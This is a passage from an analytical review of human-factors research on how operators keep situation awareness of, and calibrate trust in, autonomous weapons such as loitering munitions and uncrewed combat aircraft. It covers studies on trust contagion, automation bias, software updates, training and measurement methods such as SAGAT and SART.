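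The size of a swarm also changes during a mission, as munitions hit targets, crash or arrive as reinforcements. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 people seven-second clips of flocking drones, during which one drone vanished. The participants had to report the missing drone's colour and rate their workload. When the number of drones changed by two from one clip to the next, accuracy barely changed. But after a decrease, people tended to rate their workload at least as high as when the size had stayed the same. This effect did not appear when the number changed by eight or more, but people were less accurate after the large increases.

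The participants were members of the public watching coloured dots, and Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that software could do most such monitoring. They also think it is impractical to define one manageable swarm size for all tasks. The results modestly support adding munitions a few at a time and not assuming that an operator has recovered as soon as a few have gone.

### Who must know what

When there are too many munitions for one person, commanders can divide them among several operators. Suppose one operator near the village covers the road, another covers the ridge, and the commander learns that the relief convoy has left half an hour early. Researchers have three accounts of what these people need to know.

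Team situation awareness is the awareness each member needs for their own responsibilities, and shared situation awareness is the part that several members need in common. Stanton, Stewart and colleagues (2006) developed the idea of distributed situation awareness in *Distributed Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*. In this view, awareness belongs to the whole system of people and equipment. Members may hold different parts of it, as long as the parts are compatible and reach whoever needs them.

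| Account | Who must know about the convoy | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Team | The road operator, because the convoy affects her task | Nobody realises that her task depends on it |
| Shared | Both operators and the commander, if munitions may cross between the two areas | One operator has the new arrival time and the other has the old one |
| Distributed | Somebody, or some database, with a way to get the news to the road operator in time | The news stays in a message log that she doesn't open |

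In *What really is going on?*, Salmon, Stanton and Walker consider the distributed approach best suited to real collaborative work. Endsley has replied that criticisms of her model rest on misunderstandings. In *A comparison of shared and distributed situation awareness in teams*, Kitchin and Baber (2016) found that teams looking for a "rogue" vehicle in traffic were less accurate when each member had a different view than when all saw the same information in the same format.

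This is a reason for the two operators to keep one common map of the boundaries, friendly troops and targets already assigned, but not to see every camera feed, since neither could watch them all. The distributed account is most useful as a warning about broken links. For example, if the only recent picture of the road is aboard a munition that has lost contact, the system holds the picture but nobody can use it.

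Whether the munition itself can share awareness is more contentious. *Expansion of situations theory for exploring shared awareness in human-intelligent autonomous systems* (Humr, Canan and Demir, 2024) argues that it cannot, because such systems lack a wide enough range of responses for the situations they meet, the ability to reason about what might have happened instead, and a feedback signal comparable to pain or pleasure. The argument is conceptual rather than experimental, and the claim about reasoning is now hard to maintain for AI in general, because language models routinely answer what-if questions. A small munition may still lack all three capabilities, so it is safer to assign each task that needs any of them to a named person.

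### Whether distrust spreads

An operator who sees one munition make a mistake may lose trust in all of them. Psychologists call this system-wide trust, and they call the spread a contagion or pull-down effect. If she instead judges each munition by its own record, they call her trust component-specific. In *The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems*, Mator and Piper trace the effect to a 2009 study by Keller and Rice, in which errors by unreliable components lowered people's trust in reliable ones.

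Mator and Piper's slides describe an experiment at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base on whether it also happens to fighter pilots. *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* (Dolan, 2024) reports the outcome. Thirteen experienced US Air Force pilots, some retired, used an immersive cockpit simulator to command four collaborative combat aircraft, the uncrewed jets that Search tested. Each pilot flew six scenarios and so observed 24 aircraft.

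In four of the scenarios, one aircraft lagged behind the formation and then corrected itself. The pilots had 20 seconds to report the error before an air battle manager told them about it over the headset. At the end of each scenario, they chose one aircraft to strike a ground target. They then rated their trust in the aircraft and the mental effort each had required.

The faulty aircraft did not significantly reduce the pilots' trust in the other three, although it required more mental effort than the others. Some scenarios mixed two types of aircraft, named "Snake" and "Lion", to test whether a visible difference would help pilots keep their judgements separate, but it had no significant effect.

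With 13 pilots, the study could easily have missed a small effect, and its lead author, Joseph Lyons, told Dolan that others need to replicate it. The conditions also made it easy to judge the aircraft separately, because the fault was mild and concerned one aircraft's position, and every pilot learned which aircraft was responsible. Pilots in combat may not get such clear evidence. TWZ's *Navy Fighter Pilots Need To Gain Trust In Pilotless Wingmen* quotes a speaker who says these aircraft may be dozens or even hundreds of miles from the pilot.

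A newer experiment, in Jackson's master's thesis *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment* (2026), found the opposite. Participants monitored two drones while managing an automatic collision-avoidance aid. An unreliable drone reduced both their trust in a perfectly reliable drone and their use of it. The difference from the pilot study may be due to experience, the number of errors, or the extra task.

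People also differ. Purdue University's *New Paper on Individual Trust Bias Published in Human Factors* (2026) summarises a study by Chung and Yang in which some participants judged two machines independently. Others let their opinion of one shift their opinion of the other, more often in the same direction than in the opposite one. An average over 13 pilots could therefore hide a few whose distrust did spread from one machine to another.

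Mator and Piper regard component-specific trust as ideal because unrelated errors do not distort it. But errors in weapons that run the same software may well be related. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new version has a fault that makes it label half of all harvesters as tanks, while a sound version does so 2% of the time. After one munition mislabels a harvester, the chance that the version is faulty is

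(0.10 × 0.50) / (0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.02) ≈ 74%.

If one of four munitions makes a mistake because of a fault they all share, the operator should trust all four less, including the three that have made no mistakes. If the cause is a bent wing on one munition, she should distrust only that one. To tell these cases apart, she needs to know what caused the error and what the munitions have in common.

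In a large swarm, operators may hardly notice individual faults. *Exploring the Effects of Swarm Degradations on Trustworthiness Perceptions* (Hamdan, Capiola and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which 23 people steered a simulated swarm of 256 robots that searched for targets. One minute into each trial, the experimenters disabled between 5% and 50% of the robots. Average ratings of the swarm's trustworthiness were 3.67 out of 5 after the smallest loss and 3.09 after the largest, but the differences across the six levels were not statistically significant. An earlier study by the same group had found that larger losses made people less willing to rely on a swarm. Hamdan and colleagues acknowledge that their 2021 study had too few participants to settle the matter.

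### The F-16 study

In a later simulator study, participants received one combined recommendation from four aircraft. Scielzo and Lin (2025), in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, put 28 people in an F-16 simulator with a tablet for commanding the four aircraft. Half were military pilots, with about 1,600 flying hours on average, and half had little or no flying experience. They had to suppress enemy air defences by destroying real radar emitters and ignoring decoys.

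Each participant flew four missions with five possible targets per mission. For each target, the software combined the four aircraft's sensor data into a confidence score, and participants were supposed to treat a score above 80% as a recommendation to attack. After each decision, they learned whether it had been right. The recommendations were all good in one mission and all bad in another. A third mission had three good recommendations followed by two bad ones, and the fourth had three bad ones followed by two good ones. In two of the missions, some fishing boats also turned hostile, and participants had to steer around them.

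Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 throughout each mission. Their ratings averaged 3.82 in the two missions that were good or began well, and 2.37 in the two that were bad or began badly (p < 0.01). They also followed more recommendations and identified more targets correctly in the better missions. The trust ratings made during the missions did not significantly predict performance, though scores on a questionnaire given after each mission did correlate with it.

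Scielzo and Lin conclude that early accuracy anchored trust, since trust did not differ significantly between the mission that began well and the one that was good throughout. But the experiment can't rule out that people simply counted good recommendations, because the mission that began well had three out of five and the one that began badly had only two. A fairer test would give both missions the same number of good recommendations and change only their order.

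The study does not test whether distrust spreads from one aircraft to another, because the merged score could hide which aircraft was wrong. If software averaged four readings, three of 90% and one of 50% would give the same score as four of 80%. In the first case, one aircraft's reading is much lower than the rest, and the pilot ought to find out why. Participants could open the separate readings on the tablet, but a pilot who is steering around hostile boats may not have time to compare them.

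## How trust comes to match what a weapon can do

In the F-16 simulator, participants learned after every decision whether the software had been right. The operator above the village gets much less feedback. Her munition destroys itself on its target, smoke may hide what it hit, and she may never learn whether she was right to stop an attack. She therefore needs more than the munition's record to decide how far to trust its next label.

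### What trust rests on

*Trust in automation*, Lee and See's review of research on how people come to rely on machines, sorts the evidence for trust into three kinds. Performance is what the system does, including its past reliability. Process is how it works and whether that method suits the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether the operator is using it for that. For the munition, a good score in trials is evidence of performance, its method of matching tracks and bulk is evidence of process, and a design brief for desert warfare is evidence of purpose.

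Operators can infer little from a munition's past performance about how it will perform in places where it has never flown. Understanding how it works can fill part of that gap. Trust based on only one kind of evidence tends to be fragile, and new operators often know only what the munition is for. In one experiment that Lee and See describe, people who had read what the automation was for trusted it highly before they had much experience with it.

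Operators who trust automation too much tend to misuse it, while too little trust leads to disuse. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* misused its automated navigation system, which malfunctioned and let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills refused to use automatic controllers.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See add two further tests to calibration, because trust can be correct overall and still mislead the operator in a particular place.

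Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Suppose a munition is 95% reliable in open ground and 60% reliable in towns. An operator who trusts it 90% in open ground and 85% in towns has noticed a difference, but her trust drops by only five points when its reliability drops by 35.

Specificity is the degree to which trust depends on the particular function or moment. An operator with high functional specificity might trust the munition to follow a vehicle but not to identify one. With high temporal specificity, her trust would fall when snow started and recover when it melted. In a simulated processing plant, a fault in one automatic controller did not reduce people's trust in similar controllers that worked independently, so people can make such distinctions when the display shows which part failed.

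### When to rely on the weapon

Suppose the munition correctly identifies a target 95% of the time in open ground and 60% of the time in towns, and four in five uses are in open ground. Its overall reliability is

0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 60% = 88%.

Suppose also that the commander judges a wrongful attack to be four times as bad as a missed target. By the earlier rule for intervening, attacking is better only when the chance *p* that the munition is right satisfies

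*p* > 4 / (4 + 1) = 80%.

The munition performs above the threshold in open ground and well below it in towns. An operator who trusts it at 88% everywhere matches its average exactly but makes the wrong decision in every town. Her trust is slightly too low in open ground, but this does no harm because 88% and 95% are both above the threshold.

The table gives the results for 100 uses, counting a missed target as one unit of cost.

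| Policy | Wrongful attacks | Missed targets | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack everywhere | 12 | 0 | 48 |
| Attack only in open ground | 4 | 12 | 28 |
| Never attack | 0 | 88 | 88 |

A commander could get the best of these results without relying on the operator's judgement by drawing the search area to exclude towns. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* supports this approach. It argues that unreliability affects how, when and where people may use a weapon, but does not justify a blanket conclusion about such weapons.

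The answer depends heavily on how much worse a wrongful attack is than a missed target. If it is 50 times as bad, as in the earlier example of the surprising turn, the threshold rises to 98%, and the munition should not attack on its own identification even in open ground. The operator may also have a better option than attacking or holding back, such as sending the munition round for another look.

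People's trust may not drop at the reliability threshold implied by the costs above. Lee and See found studies in which trust declined steeply once reliability fell below 90%, 70% or 60%, depending on the system and the task. An operator whose trust held up until reliability fell to 60% would still rely on a munition that was right 70% of the time, even though the threshold is 80%.

### How trust rises and falls

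Trust changes more slowly than the machine does. In experiments that Lee and See review, trust fell gradually after a fault and recovered gradually after the fault had gone. A simple equation describes this kind of adjustment:

rate of change of trust = (observed performance − trust) / *τ*.

The time constant *τ* (tau) measures how slowly a person's trust adjusts. After a lasting change in the weapon's performance, trust moves about 63% of the way to its new level in a time *τ*, and 63% of the remaining distance in the next *τ*. A time-series model of this general kind accounted for 60% to 86% of the variance in how much operators relied on automation.

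A system's worst behaviour has a disproportionate influence on people's trust, although the equation gives good and bad performance equal weight. Early experience also has a lasting effect. When automation starts out unreliable and then improves, people trust it less than its later record justifies. The predictability of a fault matters as well as its size. In some experiments, a small fault with unpredictable results damaged trust more than a large, constant error, because people could learn to work around the constant one.

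Trust also affects the evidence people see. An operator who distrusts the munition and leaves it on the ground doesn't see it succeed. One who trusts it highly may check it less often, so her trust can keep growing even if it makes occasional mistakes. If two operators start with slightly different opinions, one can therefore end up using the munition for everything and the other not using it at all.

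### What the operator can be shown

A 2011 meta-analysis by Peter Hancock and colleagues found that trust in robots was most strongly associated with the robot's own characteristics, above all its performance. The surroundings had a moderate association with trust, and there was little evidence that the person's characteristics had an effect. Their 2021 update, which included more studies, found significant factors of all three kinds. These results concern how much people trust robots, not whether that trust matches what the robots can do.

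McGuirl and Sarter (2006) came closer to testing that in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 simulated approaches with a neural network that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half knew only the system's overall reliability. The other half also saw a continually updated display of its current confidence. NDIA, a US defence industry association, describes this display in conference slides as plotting confidence over time.

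The pilots who saw the updates had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice and estimated the system's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when it wasn't working. The pilots without updates were like the operator who knows only the 88% figure. A similar display could help her only if the munition's confidence fell when it was likely to be wrong, but decoys and unfamiliar vehicles can keep its confidence high.

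The system can instead show a cue only when the operator seems to trust it too much or too little. In a 2020 experiment by Okamura and Yamada, summarised by NDIA, every type of cue tested improved calibration compared with no cue. The munition's software might warn an operator who accepts its label for a vehicle in a town without opening the video. But the software would have to infer her trust from her behaviour, and she might have skipped the video because she had already checked the vehicle through another camera.

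In *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, Smith and Schnell (2026) tracked where participants in a fighter cockpit looked while working on combat tasks. The aircraft performed real aerial manoeuvres, and a simulated autonomous system appeared to fly it. The study compared flights with and without a system for calibrating the participants' attention. With the calibration system, participants performed better, reported more trust and had a lower workload. The better performance is encouraging, but higher trust is good only if participants had trusted the autonomous system too little before.

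### Automation bias in nine countries

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested whether knowledge of AI protects people from automation bias. About 9,000 adults in nine countries used the wings and tail of a pictured aircraft to decide whether it was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds, each person did ten rounds with a limit of seven or ten seconds. In most rounds, the person answered, received a recommendation from an AI system or a human analyst that was right or wrong at random, and could then change their answer.

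Horowitz and Kahn scored each person's background in AI from their knowledge, familiarity and experience. They estimated with a statistical model that people with the lowest scores changed their answers after AI advice 20% of the time. The rate was 25% for people with some background and 16% for those with the most. They compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know.

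These rates count changes towards both right and wrong advice, so a high rate does not by itself show automation bias. The share of changes that corrected a mistake is more informative. Among people who had done badly in practice, it rose with AI background from about 50% to nearly 70%. The drop at the top of the curve is less certain, because three-quarters of the respondents scored below about 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, and few scored near the maximum.

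### The same test at West Point

In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy and compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier experiment who were also 25 or younger and had attended university.

| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of the rounds analysed | 3.9% | 9.0% |
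| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of rounds with wrong advice (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting correct AI advice, as a share of the rounds analysed | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets followed wrong advice about half as often, even after adjustment for practice scores, age, sex and AI background. Only people whose first answer was right could be misled, and the cadets were probably right more often, so they had more opportunities to be misled. That makes their result more impressive. Their training may explain it, but the experiment didn't vary training, and the two surveys were three years apart, during which the public was exposed to AI.

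Kahn and colleagues conclude from the last row that cadets and the public were equally prone to algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is good. This conclusion is open to doubt because the analysis appears to include rounds in which the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer. Four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, so 236 cadets doing five easier rounds each would have received it about 524 times, and the analysis covers 516 rounds, nearly all of them. If so, a cadet who was right, heard the AI system agree and kept the answer would count as rejecting correct advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust from confidence in one's first answer.

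They also interpret the cadets' response to a system's reputation as calibrated trust. Cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when they read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, and 4.6% when they read that testing was still under way. But the "extensively tested" advisers in this experiment were no more accurate than the others. Paying attention to testing is generally sensible, but here the cadets were responding to a label, and nobody tested whether they would have noticed that it was unrelated to accuracy.

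### Distrust among Israeli personnel

Soldiers may also trust a targeting system too little. Schneier (2026), in *AI for Military Support*, quotes the abstract of *Black Box Warfare*, which describes two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The experiments used a close replica of a real targeting aid, and participants showed strong algorithm aversion, especially when an attack would cause high collateral damage. Explanations reduced the aversion and led participants to evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully.

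Neither the targeting aid, which recommends targets to people, nor the adviser in the aircraft task is an autonomous weapon. Hesitation would delay a strike with a targeting aid, but it could let a strike go ahead with an operator-supervised weapon, which can attack unless the operator stops it. Reducing people's aversion to advice is also an improvement only when the advice is right.

### What officers say they trust

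In an article for the Modern War Institute, Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer who teaches at the Army War College, describes his survey of officers' trust in AI-enabled weapons. In October 2023, nearly 100 officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges each read nine descriptions of an imaginary military technology and rated their trust in it from 1 to 5. Lushenko varied nine attributes at random, including the technology's precision, its degree of autonomy and the expected civilian casualties.

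The senior officers' trust fell sharply when a system was both lethal and fully autonomous. It was higher for systems with human supervision, few misidentified targets, fewer civilian casualties and international oversight. One officer wanted accuracy above 95% for any strike system without a human to hold accountable. Nearly 500 officer cadets at US universities, who took the survey a month later, were more trusting than the senior officers and more willing to accept less accurate systems that contributed a lot to the mission.

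The random variation makes this good evidence of what affects officers' opinions, but not of what they would do with a weapon, and the officers were not a representative sample. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026), which applies the survey to strategic decisions, defines trust as the decision to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably. That definition combines an attitude with an action, but one can occur without the other. *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (Lushenko, 2023) warned that officers can approve systems they do not trust.

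People who are more trusting of automation in general can be better at noticing when it fails. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures, while those who scored low detected 18.7%. Perhaps trusting people are better at adjusting their trust to the particular machine they are using. An army that picked its most sceptical recruits to supervise weapons might therefore find that they miss more failures.

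### Training with failures

Operators learn a weapon's weaknesses slowly through ordinary use. If two of an operator's first ten flights are over towns, where the munition is right 60% of the time, there is a 36% chance (0.6²) that she sees no mistake there and finishes those flights with no experience of its main weakness. Twenty staged town scenes in a simulator would show her about eight mistakes.

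The number of failures matters less than what the operator learns from them. If she learns only that the munition sometimes fails, she trusts it a little less everywhere, which makes her worse at using it in open ground. If she sees how it labels harvesters, tractors and real tanks, and finds out each time which features it matched, she can learn where the problem lies. Lee and See report that people will rely on a faulty machine if they know about the fault beforehand. But people who expect perfection may abandon a good machine after its first error.

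Trainers have to avoid creating too much distrust, since a bad first impression can last. They could first show what the munition does well, then introduce its failures and say accurately how often each occurs in real use. Practice without the automation may also help. In an experiment with a simulated aircraft, people who did an automated monitoring task by hand for ten minutes were substantially better at detecting the automation's failures afterwards.

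### After a software update

A software update can make an operator's experience with a munition out of date. The munition looks the same and keeps its name, but its track record comes from software it no longer runs. An update that makes it better at recognizing tanks in woodland may accidentally make it worse at telling tanks from harvesters. Because the update changes every munition that receives it, comparing those munitions with one another won't reveal the problem.

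A simple model shows what slow adjustment could cost. Suppose an update lowers the munition's reliability in open ground from 95% to 70%, the operator still trusts it at 95%, and each use closes a tenth of the gap between her trust and its true reliability. After *n* uses, her trust is

70% + 25% × 0.9ⁿ.

The operator's trust takes nine uses to fall below the 80% threshold. If she lets the munition attack each time until then, about three of the nine attacks will be wrongful. This assumes that she finds out what it hit. Otherwise, she would take longer to adjust.

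An update that improves the weapon creates the opposite problem. Operators who stopped using an earlier version in towns will not see that the new version works there.

According to *Principles into Practice*, JSP 936, a set of UK defence rules on AI, requires continuous assessment of AI systems throughout their lives. Operators benefit only if they receive the results. After each update, a unit could treat the weapon as partly new, tell operators which conditions the change affects, and rerun the staged failures before the weapon's next mission. Until then, the commander could restrict the munition to open ground or require approval for each attack.

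### Whether trust can be more than prediction

So far, trusting a weapon has meant predicting how often it will be right. In *Trust but Verify*, Roff and Danks (2018) argue that trusting a truly autonomous weapon requires more than this. They distinguish trust based on predictability, which suits any artefact, from the deeper trust people have in one another. A soldier may trust a comrade in a situation new to both because the soldier knows what the comrade values and believes and how the comrade tends to act.

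In their slides, *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, Roff and Danks make an argument about weapons more capable than the munition above the village. These weapons would recognise shifts in context and build plans that reach beyond an immediate goal, and the slides suggest that they are probably near-future systems. Such a weapon would be valuable because it could respond to circumstances nobody had foreseen, but for the same reason its past behaviour would be a poor guide to what it did next. Soldiers would therefore need the deeper kind of trust, which they have no way to develop under the current methods of buying weapons and training people to use them.

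A machine may not have values for anyone to understand. Lee and See point out that automation lacks intentions, although it embodies those of its designers. On this view, a soldier who trusts a weapon more than its record supports is trusting the people who built and tested it. They may deserve that trust, but they are not on the battlefield to notice when circumstances change.

The two kinds of trust may also differ less than they seem to. Knowing a comrade's values is useful because it helps a soldier predict what the comrade will do in a new situation, so deeper trust may still be a prediction, based on better evidence than a list of past actions. A soldier might get comparable evidence about a weapon from tests in many unfamiliar settings, without having to decide whether the weapon has beliefs. Those tests would need to cover the conditions an enemy might create, which is hard.

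Commanders can also avoid the problem by giving the weapon less freedom. A munition that searches one field for twenty minutes may be predictable enough, while one that chooses its own route and targets across a province may not be. McFarland observes in *Reconciling Trust and Control* that governments discussing regulation focus on people's ability to constrain what a weapon does, and almost never discuss relying on trust in the system. Roff and Danks could fairly reply that tight limits sacrifice much of autonomy's usefulness, so the pressure to loosen them will remain.

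### Operators as animal handlers

Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, compares trust in autonomous systems to soldiers' trust in the dogs they work with, which falls between trust in a tool and trust in a comrade. A handler cannot see why a dog acts as it does, and the dog may disobey. The handler can still learn when it is likely to misbehave and decide whether to let it off the leash. Wood proposes that people see themselves as handlers of opaque autonomous systems rather than users.

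His account of trust draws on work by Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, who divide it into four parts. Capability and reliability concern a system's performance, while sincerity and ethics concern its morality. If reliability means hitting targets, a weapon that often holds fire near civilians might seem less reliable but more ethical, a difference that a single trust rating would hide.

Handlers would start working with the system during its training. They would see the data it learns from and the mistakes it makes, and try to trick or break it. On a mission, they would be responsible for what it does and could refuse to use it if the danger to civilians was too great. Afterwards, they would help technicians work out what went wrong and have a say in its retraining.

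Wood discusses where the comparison between dogs and autonomous weapons fails. A fault in networked software can spread to many weapons, whereas one dog's mistake doesn't spread to other dogs. Handlers also have to watch for different signs, because a dog may err out of fear, while software may err because of bad data or electronic attack. It is also unclear how an AI system could be sincere.

Handlers may also become too attached to their machines. Wood cites reports of a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to recover a robot. To reduce this risk, he suggests pairing a handler with a particular AI program and loading that program into a vehicle or aircraft just before a mission, so the program would survive if the machine were lost.

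That arrangement would suit loitering munitions, which are destroyed when they attack, but it does not solve the problem of software updates. Handlers can see their dogs change gradually, but a program's behavior can change suddenly when it is retrained. Involving the handler in retraining would help only if the handler also had time to relearn how the program behaved.

Wood notes that owners may trust their pets more than an animal psychologist would, and takes this as evidence that trust depends more on familiarity than on technical knowledge. But he admits in a footnote that owners are not always as good as the psychologist at predicting what their animals will do. Someone who trusts an animal more but predicts its behavior less well may be overtrusting it. Wood wants handlers to have reliable gut feelings for moments when there is no time to check, and those feelings can become reliable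 only if handlers regularly find out when they were wrong.

The proposal also assumes that a handler can watch one system closely, which is difficult for an operator supervising a dozen munitions. If the radio link fails, the handler is still responsible for the weapon but can no longer recall it.

Wood presents the approach as a sketch that needs further work with policymakers and the military. Its central claim could be tested with fairly few resources. Before each trial, experienced handlers and newcomers who had only a written record of the munition's past errors would predict whether it was about to make a mistake. If the handlers did no better than the newcomers, their feel for the munition would not be a good reason to let it attack.

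## How understanding and trust are measured

Researchers infer an operator's understanding and trust from her answers, eye movements, pulse and actions with the weapon, because they cannot observe either directly. Other factors also affect each of these measures, and several of the methods disrupt the work being studied.

### Freezing the task

The best-known test of situation awareness is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley introduced in the late 1980s. The operator works in a simulator. At a moment she can't predict, the experimenter freezes the simulation, blanks the screens and asks her what is where, what it means and what will happen next. The experimenter then compares her answers with the simulator's record.

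For an autonomous weapon, the experimenter needs two sets of correct answers, one for the surroundings and one for the weapon's software.

| Question during the freeze | Correct for the field | Correct for the munition's software |
|---|---|---|
| What is beside the barn? | A harvester | An armoured vehicle |
| How many people are on the road? | Four | None |
| What happens in the next minute? | The people reach the barn | The munition dives at the barn |

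An operator who answers "an armoured vehicle" to the first question has read her screen correctly but misunderstood what is in the field. Testers can detect this error only if they ask about the field and the software separately, and they also need a record of what the software registered at the moment of the freeze. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends building in such recording, which it calls cognitive instrumentation. It also acknowledges that the recording adds cost, can produce more data than testers can handle, and may still not explain what an AI component did.

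Operators can't easily bluff on SAGAT, because each answer is either right or wrong. Its main drawback is that experimenters have to freeze the task to ask the questions, which they can do in a simulator but not in an aircraft in flight. Operators may also learn from the questions what to watch. For example, an operator who had to count the people on the road at the first freeze may watch the road more closely afterwards. Experimenters try to limit this by drawing the questions at random from a long list.

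Blanking the screens also makes the method partly a test of memory. An operator who doesn't memorise the battery level, because she can read it whenever she needs it, will get that question wrong even if she is just as good at her job. The Situation Present Assessment Method avoids this by leaving the screens on. The experimenter asks a question while the operator works and times her answer, on the assumption that someone who knows the answer, or knows where to find it, will reply sooner. But operators also reply more slowly when they are busy, and a question in the last 20 seconds before a dive could make the operator miss her chance to veto it.

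Freezes also yield little data. If an operator answers 15 of 20 questions correctly, the 95% confidence interval for her true accuracy runs from about 51% to 91%. Testers therefore need many operators or many freezes to tell a good display from a mediocre one.

### Rating one's own awareness

The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) needs only a sheet of paper after the mission. In its usual form, the operator rates ten things from 1 to 7. Three concern the demands of the situation, such as its complexity. Four concern the attention she could supply, such as her concentration and spare capacity, and the other three concern her understanding, such as the quality of the information she had. The score is

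awareness = understanding − (demand − supply).

The formula mixes awareness with workload and effort, so very different missions can get the same score. Suppose an operator rates a quiet mission 12 for understanding, 6 for demand and 14 for supply. Her score is 12 − (6 − 14) = 20. If she then rates a hectic mission 14 for understanding, 18 for demand and 24 for supply, her score is again 14 − (18 − 24) = 20.

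SART doesn't interrupt the mission, but an operator can't lower her rating for people she never noticed. That may be one reason Endsley found that people's ratings of their own awareness poorly matched objective tests of it. SART is more useful as a measure of confidence. If testers use both SART and SAGAT, they can find operators who feel well informed but answer SAGAT's questions wrongly. Those operators are unlikely to look again before a strike because they already feel well informed.

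### Following the eyes

An eye tracker records where the operator looks, for how long and in what order, without interrupting her. If she never looked at the road in the 30 seconds before a dive, that is strong evidence that she didn't know who was there. Looking at the road doesn't prove that she did know, because people often look straight at something without taking it in. An operator may also stare at the harvester for ten seconds and mistake it for a tank. Gaze data therefore measure only part of perception, and testers have to infer comprehension and projection from other evidence.

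Researchers also use gaze to measure trust, since people tend to watch a machine less when they trust it more. Vogl and colleagues interpreted their aviators' glances this way. But the same glance at the munition's label can count as good awareness in one experiment and distrust in another. It might also mean that the label is hard to read.

### Asking people how much they trust

Questionnaires are by far the most common measure of trust, partly because researchers can easily adapt them. *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments* (Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues, 2023) describes several. A checklist by Jian and colleagues has 12 items on trust and distrust in automation. A questionnaire by Wojton and colleagues has nine items and separates how well people think they understand a system from how well they think it performs. Malle and Ullman's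 has 16 items and separates trust in a system's performance from trust in its morals. Schaefer's asks people what percentage of the time they expect a machine to behave in a certain way, which makes their answers easier to compare with the machine's test record.

According to Hartzler and colleagues, many trust questionnaires have no meaningful connection to a theory of trust, haven't been shown to agree with other measures of it, or are hard to use during an experiment. People usually fill them in between sessions or at the end, when an operator's trust may differ from what it was when the munition began its dive. Testers also need to compare an operator's score with the weapon's reliability to tell whether her trust is well calibrated.

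Hartzler and colleagues tested a rating that people update while they work, to track trust as it changes. The later F-16 study used a similar rating. Twenty-eight people, 11 of whom had served in the military, directed four or eight simulated drones to find tornado survivors and bring them supplies. Software suggested flight paths, switching every three minutes between good suggestions and poor ones that could send a drone through smoke. When prompted at regular intervals, participants updated their trust rating, on a scale from 1 to 5, by pressing one of three keys to raise, keep or lower it.

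The ratings partly matched behaviour. Participants accepted suggestions without reading them more often when their last rating was high, and the overall link between ratings and responses was statistically significant (p < 0.001). However, this link is based on few cases of blind trust, because participants accepted only 23 of 841 sets of suggestions unread. They rejected 96 unread and read most of the rest. The ratings had no meaningful correlation with task performance. Participants also often ignored the prompts until a researcher reminded them to respond, and the reminders added an unknown amount of work.

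Only 15 of the 28 participants said afterwards that they had noticed differences in the quality of the suggestions. But the other 13 also accepted good suggestions significantly more often than poor ones after reading them. A questionnaire alone would not have shown this.

### Watching what people do

Researchers can observe reliance without questioning the operator. They record whether she accepts a recommendation unread, checks it first or rejects it unread, and usually take these as signs of high, moderate and low trust. For a weapon, this is also the closest measure to what matters, since a wrongful strike depends on what the operator did rather than how she felt.

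An operator's reasons for accepting or checking a recommendation are harder to observe than the choice itself. Hartzler and colleagues think their participants checked many recommendations because the workload was low. They note that people with too much work accept even recommendations they don't trust. Testers who want to use reliance as a measure of trust therefore need a task in which checking takes effort but is still possible.

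### Pulse, skin and face

Physiological measures also don't require asking operators questions. In Schaefer, Brewer and colleagues' *Human–Autonomy Teaming* (2020), an Army simulation study, 28 cadets worked in pairs to operate an armed robotic vehicle on a virtual gunnery range. One cadet drove the vehicle and the other controlled its weapon, while a retired master gunner played the commander. Each pair engaged five targets that stayed visible for 100 seconds and five for 50 seconds.

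Wristbands recorded the cadets' heart rate and the electrical activity of their skin, and cameras recorded their faces. The researchers also analysed the crews' speech, questionnaires, and the time each crew took to fire on and hit a target. They concluded that no single kind of measure captures trust in a team, and that questionnaires and performance ratings capture only part of it.

This conclusion is reasonable as advice to collect several kinds of data, but harder to support as a finding about trust. When a questionnaire and a pulse reading disagree, they may reflect different parts of trust, or the pulse may reflect something else, such as excitement or the effort of aiming. Nobody has a true value of trust to check them against. The equipment can also introduce errors. Schaefer and colleagues added an appendix comparing heart-rate values that the wristband had derived incorrectly with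 values they had computed from its raw signal.

### Nine pilots in a dogfight

An experiment funded by the US Air Force Test Pilot School used such measures in nine live-flight scenarios. Nine evaluation pilots each rode in an aircraft that an autonomous agent controlled during a dogfight. They had to monitor the agent while also acting as mission manager. The researchers recorded the pilots' eye movements, mental workload and performance as mission managers.

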